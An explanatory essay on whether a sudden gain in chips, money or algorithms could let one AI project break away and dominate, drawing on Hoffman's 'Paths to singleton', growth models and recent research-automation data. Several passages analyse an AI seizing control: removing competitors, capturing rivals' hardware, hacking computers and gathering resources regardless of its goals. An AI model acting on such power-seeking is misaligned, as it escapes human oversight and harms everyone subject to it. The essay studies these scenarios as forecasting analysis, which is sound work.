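# Could a sudden gain in resources let one AI project dominate all others?

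## What is the argument that one project could break away?

Several companies and states are developing advanced artificial intelligence, and people who study the subject disagree about whether they will stay roughly level. Many expect them to, because rivals copy each other's methods, buy each other's products and hire each other's staff. Alternatively, a single AI project (a company, government programme or AI system that develops AI under one direction) could pull so far ahead that nobody can contest its power. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog essay *Paths to singleton* (2016) describes how one project could do this by suddenly getting far more resources than the rest, even in a world that otherwise favours many projects.

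At the end of 2026 the leading projects are close together. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, while OpenAI's best model had 57 and Google's had 50. Three weeks later a Google model had 60 points, but OpenAI had already overtaken it and another Anthropic model led them both, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order also depends on the measure. The website Arena ranks models by users' blind votes. In the week to 22 November, Google's models took the first three places there, with Meta fourth and Anthropic's best model seventh, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

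Now suppose that five such projects each have a million AI chips, and that within a few months one of them has ten million. A government might have handed over its data centres, or the project's researchers might have found a training method that gets ten times as much out of each chip, which would have much the same effect. The other four may catch up, as lagging companies have done before. But if AI does much of the work of improving AI, the leading project could use its tenfold advantage to improve its AI faster than the others, and the gap could keep growing while they try to close it.

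### Being ahead, being unbeatable and being in control

The argument only makes sense if we distinguish three things that are easily confused: a project being ahead, being unbeatable, and running the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls being unbeatable a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on foreign governments' fears of an American lead in AI, adds that the holder must be able to keep the position indefinitely, and calls it deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible.

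Being ahead in AI is a much weaker condition than having a decisive advantage. Grace points out that AI could outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties would control different copies of it, as usually happens with a new technology. Even a decisive advantage doesn't guarantee dominance. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that whoever has one might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

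Members of the reading group applied these distinctions to the years just after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One thought the US could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities, but chose not to. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany, and that a few bombs would more likely have sent its army across the rest of Europe. They agreed that the US was ahead and that nobody took over, but even with seventy years of hindsight they could not agree on whether the lead was decisive. This suggests that a decisive lead in AI will be hard to recognise in advance.

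A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several actors hold comparable power through AI. Grace (2015), in *Event*, describes a society with "a large number of similarly influential agents". In a unipolar outcome, one actor holds power that no other actor or coalition can contest. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) draws the same contrast.

Bostrom and Hoffman use "singleton" differently. Bostrom (2005), who introduced the term in this sense, defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Hoffman uses the term to mean one superintelligent agent that controls everything.

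In a May 2016 comment on the essay, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked where "cooperative singletons" fit, meaning worlds in which actors with different goals cooperate so thoroughly that they act as one. Hoffman conceded that the line is blurry and called this a major weakness of trying to divide the possibilities cleanly. One of Hoffman's borderline cases is a world in which most AIs agree to share power and jointly build an overseer that could take over any of them but only enforces the agreement. Hoffman would count a world as multipolar if its AIs leave each other alone only because they gain more by expanding into unclaimed space than by fighting.

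"Unipolar" is a more useful term than "singleton" for discussing a breakaway. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could be a federation that everyone chose to join, without any project breaking away.

### Why there might be many projects by default

Hoffman's argument about sudden gains is an argument about what could overcome the ordinary forces that keep projects level, so those forces come first.

The simplest way for rivals to keep up is to buy the leader's advances, which anyone with capital can do if the leader earns most by selling each one as soon as it is marketable. Grace gives the example of writing, whose inventor might have been tempted to keep it secret and grow powerful alone, but would probably have been wrong to do so. A project that keeps its methods secret may still earn most by renting out its AI, and rich rivals can then use that AI to help build their own. The leading companies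 now rent out their AI. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 per million that the model writes. Rental closes less of the gap if a company rents out its second-best model and keeps the best for its own research, a possibility that Hoffman's essay leaves aside.

Leaks can also help followers catch up. Finding something is easier when you know it exists, so a follower researching methods that evidently work may move faster than a leader exploring unknown ground, even if the leader tries to keep its secrets.

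Diminishing returns are the subtlest of the four. Hoffman points out that a specialist who can save half a cent per transaction is worth hiring for a chain with thousands of restaurants but not for a single restaurant. Similarly, an economy of a given size may reward AI research only up to some level. Projects below that level profit from catching up, while those above it gain nothing from further research, so they bunch together until the economy grows. According to Hoffman, this stops working if investment in AI stays more profitable than every other investment and projects either cannot borrow or have grown large relative to all the capital available. The strategy that earns a project the most is then also the one that makes it the most intelligent. If there are also increasing returns to intelligence, the leader could become impossible to catch.

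Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a section to Grace's discussion, argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The estimate depends heavily on the budget. By the same arithmetic, a project spending $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues against the wider view associated with Christiano, which he summarises as a faster Industrial Revolution in which trade and theft spread each advance and coalitions counterbalance whoever is in front.

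### The argument, premise by premise

Researchers were asking what decides between these outcomes before Hoffman wrote. In January 2015 the research group AI Impacts held a workshop in Berkeley with the economist Robin Hanson. The group's *List of multipolar research projects* proposes identifying "considerations that might tip us between multipolar and unipolar scenarios". It also proposes collecting records of how "lumpy" past progress in AI has been, because large, irregular jumps would make a single project more likely to gain a substantial advantage.

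Hoffman's essay deals with one family of such considerations. Its starting point is that each project has an endowment: everything it can use at a given time to improve its AI, including hardware, software, data, money and what accountants call goodwill (relationships with researchers, working practices, documentation). Normally endowments grow smoothly. The argument concerns a sudden resource gain, a large jump in one project's endowment that its rivals do not share and cannot match at once. Laid out in steps, it runs:

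1. One project gains a large amount of resources quickly.
2. It turns them into better AI.
3. The better AI speeds up further improvement, so the lead grows.
4. The lead becomes large enough for the project to remove its competitors.

Hoffman claims only that one project could break away, and each step of the argument can fail. The essay is a framework for sorting arguments. Hoffman presents no data and does not say which outcome is more likely.

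The gain may be neither sudden nor limited to one project. Chips take time to arrive, and people notice large orders. An AI that could do most human jobs more cheaply might earn enormous sums, but it would need many people's cooperation, and regulators could delay it long enough for other projects to catch up. Hoffman's discussion of illicit gains suggests that taking a very large sum may provoke a response that defeats the attempt, while taking a small sum might not set a project apart, because several projects could each do so before any of them had turned the money into hardware.

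A project may also struggle to turn resources into better AI, because extra hardware may help less and less if the algorithms stay the same. Hoffman thinks a project that works on its own algorithms might still keep gaining a lot from more resources. This is a guess about the returns to research, and much of the argument depends on it.

To show how a lead could grow, Hoffman imagines a project that eventually stops maximising its income and puts all of its AI's work into improving the AI. Rivals can catch up if the results leak or the returns diminish, but they cannot catch up by spending money if most of the progress stays private. Growth models can be used to work out fairly exactly when each would happen. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines the related question of when feedback turns a whole economy's temporary lead into a lasting one.

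Removing competitors is the largest step. Hoffman observes that strong humans rarely take everything from the weak, because conquest takes great effort and because the most valuable thing to capture is often the other person, and enslaving people destroys most of their value. Neither reason necessarily applies to AI. A much stronger system might win with little effort, and since it can copy itself, it could use captured hardware as well as the previous owner did. In Hoffman's simple model, an agent attacks when it expects to seize more than it would have gained by putting the same effort elsewhere.

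Several things complicate that model. Victims could rig their hardware to become useless on capture. Other agents could band together to punish attackers. Conquest would use fewer resources if the loser negotiated a surrender. An AI holding 30% of two rivals' combined resources might give in if the winner altered its goals to spend up to 30% of the total on what the loser wanted. A weaker AI that has specialised in conflict might also defeat a stronger one that has neglected defence. In *The polarity problem*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, the result depends on whether the leader can attack before the follower has caught up enough to defend itself. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that even the first state to build AI as capable as the best human experts could completely dominate the others.

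All four steps have to succeed, so the full sequence is less likely than any single step. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all four would succeed about 24% of the time. (Hoffman gives no probabilities; the 70% is only an illustration.) But every step gets easier as the gain gets bigger, so a low estimate for a tenfold gain is weak evidence about a thousandfold one.

The argument gets much of its force from a further assumption that the change goes only one way. Hoffman assumes that an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any rival, so a multipolar world that becomes a singleton can never turn back. Even small risks then accumulate, and a 1% chance of a successful breakaway each year comes to about 63% over a century. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies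 allow it to prevent internal challenges.

Hoffman concluded that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters. Cotton-Barratt objected that slower paths become relevant again if nobody takes the fast one or somebody blocks it. Hoffman then made the narrower claim that a slower path can be ignored until something impedes the faster one. Cotton-Barratt also raised the case of an AI that values *not* seizing control. This case challenges Hoffman's starting assumption that powerful AIs will gather resources and remove threats whatever their goals are, which treats being able to take over as the same as doing it. Hoffman agreed that such an AI could change the dynamic a lot, but thought one was unlikely to exist unless somebody built it that way as a safety measure.

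### What a project could suddenly gain

Hoffman lists five kinds of resource: algorithmic insight, prestige, money, computing hardware and training data. A project can convert them into one another, "though not necessarily at consistent or favorable exchange rates", which makes it much harder to describe a project as simply having ten times the resources of its rivals.

Money is the easiest resource to exchange, but a project has to turn it into chips, salaries or data before it is useful, and each conversion takes time. Hoffman estimated that renting computing power in 2016 cost ten times as much as owning it, so a project that rented to save time would have got a tenth of the computing for its windfall. Hardware is more directly useful to an AI project, and it becomes more valuable as AIs take over the research, because their speed depends on the machines they run on. A project might get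 hardware through a windfall or by breaking into other people's computers.

Prestige attracts the best researchers, who want to work with each other and on the most advanced projects. It may attract some whom money would not. However, it requires publicity, so a project can hardly build it in secret, and it should matter less once AIs do most of the work. Data matters when someone owns an unusually useful collection that is not on the public internet. Algorithmic insight is the hardest to discuss, because describing an idea in advance is nearly the same as having it. An idea that made all further research much easier could quickly put its discoverer ahead.

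In a Facebook comment that Hoffman copied in June 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the list needed a section on an AI that "cracks protein folding and builds nanotechnology", and more generally on critical technological thresholds. Once an AI can model a field at all, it might master that field very fast, either by improving itself or because far more hardware is already available than it needs (a "hardware overhang").

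This gain differs in kind from Hoffman's five, which are all inputs to making better AI. A breakthrough in weapons or manufacturing is something AI produces, and it could let a project remove its competitors without first widening its lead over a long period. A project's rank on AI benchmarks would then be a poor guide to its power. Half of Yudkowsky's example has happened in a mild form. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of most known proteins, and the company made the predictions public. Nanotechnology did not follow, though predicting the structures of natural proteins is a long way from designing machines out of them.

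### What changes when actors look ahead

Hoffman considers actors with progressively more foresight. In the first case, nobody plans ahead, and each project does whatever increases its power fastest at the moment. A singleton may then be impossible, so easy to form that one arises without anybody intending it, or possible only through an extraordinary effort that no short-sighted actor would make.

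Next, Hoffman adds a single actor with foresight and a large pool of resources, such as a government, a corporation or a very rich individual. If a singleton can't be achieved, this actor has no reason to do anything special. If one will emerge anyway, the actor might hire away the leading project's researchers, spy on it, sabotage it, lobby for regulation, or persuade it to build AI that serves the actor's own goals. Hoffman warns that a failed attempt at suppression could make the leading project rush ahead and neglect safety. If a singleton is possible only with extraordinary resources, the actor may decide to commit them. A sudden resource gain can therefore be a deliberate investment by someone who has understood the argument, as well as an accident or a discovery.

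When actors all anticipate one another, the effects go in both directions. An actor who expects others to try for a singleton weighs winning everything against getting nothing, rather than against a tolerable life of trade among equals. Hoffman points out that one actor who believes a singleton is feasible is enough to start such a race. Even if the others all think that actor is wrong, they still have to invest in self-defence. Secrecy makes this worse, because they must also worry about projects they have never heard of.

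However, projects that do not expect to win alone can share their insights and advance faster than a project that keeps its insights to itself. They can also act together against a leader if they detect it early enough, so the kind of resource matters here too. Rivals can see the suppliers, buildings and large amounts of electricity that ten million chips need, but only a handful of people may know about an algorithmic insight until its effects show.

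## When does a one-time gain last, and when does it fade?

If a project suddenly gets ten times as many chips as its rivals, five years later its AI might be thousands of times better than theirs, or hardly better at all. The outcome depends mainly on whether the next improvement is easier or harder for a better AI to make. Hoffman worked through the possibilities in another essay, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, using a growth model simple enough to calculate by hand.

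### The growth rule

The model starts from Bostrom's account of how fast a system gets smarter. Call the system's intelligence I. Its optimisation power, O, is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving it, and its recalcitrance, R, is the amount of work it takes to raise I by one unit. Intelligence then rises at a rate proportional to O divided by R. Two assumptions simplify this. Intelligence is itself a capacity to do such work, so I and O can share a unit. And the AI eventually does far more of the work than the people around it, so O becomes roughly equal to I. If R changes as some power of I, the whole account reduces to one equation:

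dI/dt = A·I^α

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises over time t, and A is a constant that sets the overall pace. The returns exponent α determines how that speed changes as the AI improves. With α = 1, each added unit of intelligence takes the same amount of work, and growth is exponential. With α = 0, a system twice as smart faces improvements that are twice as hard, so its intelligence rises no faster than before. Between 0 and 1, growth speeds up in absolute terms but slows down as a percentage. Above 1, improvements get easier as the AI gets smarter, and the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

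Suppose two projects follow this rule with A = 0.5 a year. They were level until a sudden gain doubled one project's AI, so the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1.

| α | Levels of leader and follower | Leader's level divided by follower's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 and 6 after ten years | falls from 2 to 1.2 | 2 years |
| 1 | 297 and 148 after ten years | stays at 2 | 1.39 years |
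| 2 | 20 and 1.8 after 0.9 years | rises from 2 to 11 | 1 year |

With α = 2, the leader's level reaches infinity after one year and the follower's after two. No real system can do that, so a curve like this can only describe events up to some earlier point.

In all three cases, the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, but later, because a project's speed of progress depends only on its current level and not on how it got there. A one-time gain therefore gives the leader a fixed time lead, equal to the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The value of α determines how much of an advantage that lead gives.

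A one-time gain gives a shorter time lead when α is high, but that short lead can be decisive, while the much longer lead at a low α can be harmless. Under the same rule, a tenfold gain gives a time lead of 18 years if α is 0, 4.6 years if α is 1 and 1.8 years if α is 2. If α is 2, even a billionfold gain would give a lead of less than two years, because the follower itself needs only two years to diverge.

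The ratio lead (the leader's level divided by the follower's) also depends on the scale used to measure those levels. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds. A constant twofold lead in the odds is therefore a constant gap in Elo points, and nobody knows which kind of scale is the natural one for intelligence. A time lead of eight months is the same on both scales.

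The example treats the gain as a single jump in the level of the AI, but a project that keeps its extra chips can go on using them to run more AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes a version of the equation from recent economics that multiplies the speed of progress by the amount of compute raised to a power. This power is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If it were 0.5, a project with ten times the chips would go through the same levels of AI about 3.2 times as fast as its rivals. As long as the rivals didn't buy as many chips, the project's lead would grow without limit at α = 1, and even at α = 0 the ratio of its AI's level to theirs would approach 3.2 instead of 1.

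### Hardware without the software to match

Hoffman's second model separates capability into software (S) and hardware (H) and makes it depend on S^p·H^q. (Hoffman calls these exponents α and β, but they are different from the returns exponent above.) If q is 0.5, ten times the hardware gives only about 3.2 times the capability, the square root of 10.

In this model, an AI can put its effort into earning money to buy hardware or into improving its own algorithms. Hoffman shows that it should put a share p/(p+q) of its effort into software, or half if the two exponents are equal. The price of hardware doesn't affect this share. When chips get cheaper, the project gets more of them for the same effort.

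This split holds only for a project whose software and hardware are already in balance. A tenfold windfall of chips upsets that balance. Another chip then adds little, while a software improvement raises the output of ten times as many machines as before, so the project should put all its effort into software until the balance is restored.

Suppose p and q are both 0.5, and a balanced rival grows at the rate used in the α = 1 row of the table. A project with ten times the rival's hardware is at first 3.2 times as capable. If it works only on software, it needs about 1.4 years to bring its software into line with its hardware, and by then it is ten times as capable as the rival was at the start. The rival's capability has doubled by then, so the project's lead is about fivefold, and it stays there. A lopsided gain therefore gives a lead that is at first smaller than the gain itself, but the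 lead later makes up part of the difference if the project uses its chips well.

A windfall of money is also limited by what it can buy. Hoffman assumes that a project can buy hardware but must develop its own software. If hardware and software have equal exponents, then once outside money makes up more than half of the project's total investment, more money can only make the project more lopsided toward hardware.

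In the model, it also matters whether the supply of chips can grow. Growth is explosive when p + q is above 1 if a project can keep adding both inputs, but if its chips are fixed, p alone has to be above 1. A project with both exponents at 0.6 would grow explosively if it could keep buying chips and would slow down if it couldn't. All of this assumes that rivals can't buy the leader's software.

### How quickly do the returns diminish?

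Most estimates of the returns exponent are for the harder case, in which the chips are fixed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen once AI can do every task in AI research. Their example starts with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

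If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in the model progress becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line between these outcomes is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

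If one project starts with its first doubling already complete, it is two months ahead of an otherwise identical rival. In the fizzling case, that lead soon amounts to less than half a doubling. In the explosive case, the leader diverges after six months, when its rival has completed only four doublings.

Eth and Davidson summarise the returns with r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. An r above 1 means an explosion. If additional researchers don't get in each other's way, the returns exponent is α = 2 − 1/r, so α is above 1 exactly when r is.

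The best single estimate comes from image recognition, where the research group Epoch put r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for related fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because the image-recognition figure leaves out new capabilities and the gains from adapting a model after its main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical progress with growing computing power for experiments, which would not be available in an explosion on fixed hardware.

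The formula converts this range to an α between 0 and 1.5. An α of 0 is the first row of the table, where the twofold lead shrinks to 7 against 6, while an α of 1.5 is well into explosive growth. So we can't tell from these data whether a one-time gain would last.

Even a fading lead could be large for a while. Eth and Davidson think the first doubling after full automation might take about a month. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year before slowing down. If a rival reached full automation three months after the leader, the leader's software would then be about five times as good as the rival's, although the ratio would shrink afterwards.

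### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

The drop from 1–4 to 0.5–2 is a rough allowance for fixed computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this constraint directly. They show that an explosion can happen on fixed chips only if research labour is a good substitute for computing power and AI improves itself faster than new ideas get harder to find. If labour is a poor substitute, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider "fairly implausible".

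Economists measure the first condition with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but below 1, scarce compute limits output however much labour is added. Hoffman's S^p·H^q has an elasticity of exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and these became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw computing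 power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to choose between these two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. An error in this fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction were constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The optimistic estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they changed how they priced compute.

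Which kind of sudden gain is worth having depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. If it can, a discovery that lets a project run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips might help as much as having ten times as many chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, the discovery would soon stop helping, while the extra chips would keep helping.

One way around the bottleneck is to extrapolate from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed skill at extrapolation doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. The skill would have to keep improving as AI improves.

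### How much of the research does AI already do?

In late 2026 AI does a growing part of the research, but people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs models for users (25%).

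This work already uses a lot of computing. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an earlier OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day. A project that suddenly got more chips could therefore use some of them straight away to run agents that do research, which was hardly possible when Hoffman wrote.

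It is harder to say how much research this labour produces, because progress evidently doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. But they estimate that their productivity has risen about fourfold, and technical workers in a broader survey put their own increase at 1.4 to 2 times.

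In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) studied a different part of the job, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The AI model plans the experiments and a separate coding agent carries them out, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They recruited 24 experts to attempt the same eight tasks and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

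Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match a given result with less than half the computing time. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This looks like the kind of growing skill that could ease a compute bottleneck.

However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no components that were new to the literature. (The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not call for one.) Real research often has no visible scoring method, and when they hid it on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested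 fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.

The test also gives the models a problem to solve, so it doesn't measure how well they choose one. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. This suggests that people are still better at choosing what to work on.

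Jaffe and Sherburn measured the saving in time on a single chip, where each experiment can build on the one before. A windfall of ten times the chips would let a project run more experiments at once, but wouldn't give it more rounds of learning from the results. Spending more compute on the AI's own thinking between experiments might help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older Claude model think much longer, the total cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by 38%, though the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes zero.

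### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combined figures like these in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In the feedback loop they study, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. If an initial increase in research effort produces a larger one after one trip around the loop, progress accelerates by itself.

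They estimate the first two links from past data. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort yields about 1% more efficiency. Capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks), has risen about 6.5 points each time effective training compute grew by a factor of 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, raises research effort by at least 15%.

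Cunningham and colleagues had little evidence for the third link. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported their fourfold speed-up over roughly the same period, which is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop wasn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

This is weak reassurance. Another estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Other corrections go the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. They also note that OpenAI's use of research compute for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster than threefold, which would make each unit of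 it less productive. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two members of the team call the third link the most uncertain and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn then added their own result to this calculation, since better-designed experiments get more out of the existing chips. If AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still went to humans, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so their real share of the budget is probably above that limit.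 By this calculation, replacing the last human researchers would make a much larger difference than replacing the first ones.

A self-sustaining acceleration could still be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose two processes each take half of a project's computing and AI can improve only one of them. Even perfecting that one would cut the total computing by at most half. In the growth rule, α would be above 1 during the spurt and below 1 after it, so the lead of the first project to go through the spurt would widen and then shrink.

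### How long does each round take?

The growth rule assumes that an AI improves continuously, but in practice designing and training each new model can take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. It shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement from one generation to the next.

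Suppose both projects in the α = 2 example can improve their AI only once every half year. After one year the leader is at 5.3 and the follower at 1.6, and after two years they are at 49 and 3.7. Neither project diverges, whereas under the continuous rule both would have done so by then. The leader's advantage still grows from twofold to thirteenfold in two years, so a project can pull far ahead without infinite growth.

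Training runs could get shorter. Eth and Davidson point out that a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could be split between making runs three times faster and making models ten times larger. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that runs probably can't keep getting shorter, because some steps take a minimum amount of time. Progress would then grow exponentially at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off near some limit.

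According to the paper, it would also be impossible to confirm an explosion from a limited stretch of data. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would look explosive, but a curve that continued this way would never diverge, meaning reach infinity in a finite time. Divergence depends on the returns at every level of growth, and researchers can only measure the levels already passed. Measurements near the threshold are especially unhelpful, because small errors in them produce completely different forecasts.

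The same delay between two projects can produce different capability gaps in different phases. If a follower stays six months behind the leader while both projects' AI doubles in capability every six months, the leader's AI is twice as capable. If automation later shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. If both projects eventually reach the same limit, the follower gets there six months after the leader and their capabilities become equal, unless the leader has used its advantage by then to stop it.

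## How much of a lead would extra computing power buy?

Computing power is the easiest to measure of the resources a project might suddenly gain. Researchers have estimated how many AI chips exist, who uses them and how fast their number is growing. We can use these estimates to check whether the opening example, in which one project goes from a million chips to ten million within months, is realistic. At the end of 2025, the largest projects could not have multiplied their chips by ten, because the world did not have enough of them. Some could have doubled their compute or a little more, which would have been worth a lead of between a few months and a year.

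### What more compute does for a model

A company might have the best model because it used the most compute, or because it knows something that others don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

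ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Compute here means the operations used to train the model. The period term covers methods that the whole field adopts over time. The company term, or "secret sauce", covers whatever lets one developer regularly get more out of the same compute, and the remainder is specific to each model. According to the equation, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

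Mertens and colleagues then looked at frontier models, the best of each period. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30% to 85% and training compute rose almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, and summarise this as 80–90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

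Away from the frontier, methods matter much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold during the period, and company techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to the fall. A lead that a project buys with chips therefore gets cheaper to match after the project has moved on. Efficiency also varies a lot within each company. A model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, so a tenfold gain in chips is smaller than the ordinary spread between one developer's models. (Some of this spread comes from models that specialise in different things.)

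The 80–90% figure probably overstates what the next tenfold increase would do. It relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that is about eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. When Mertens and colleagues left such estimates out, compute contributed about twice as much to progress at the frontier as shared methods did, instead of four times as much. The coefficient of 0.79 also comes from a sample in which most models were made outside the ten major developers. For the larger half of the major developers' models, the coefficient is only 0.47, which would mean that compute explains about 70% of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

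We also can't use a regression like this to predict what would happen if a company suddenly received chips and nothing else. By the time companies trained larger models, they usually had more staff and better data too. The company term removes only constant differences between companies, so the estimated effect of compute may include improvements that came from these or other changes.

However, extra chips could do more than the equation implies. It counts only the compute used to train each model, but companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. Those experiments lead to better methods, which the equation attributes to the company or to the whole field. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although compute was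 still the largest factor.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to do as many operations per second. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

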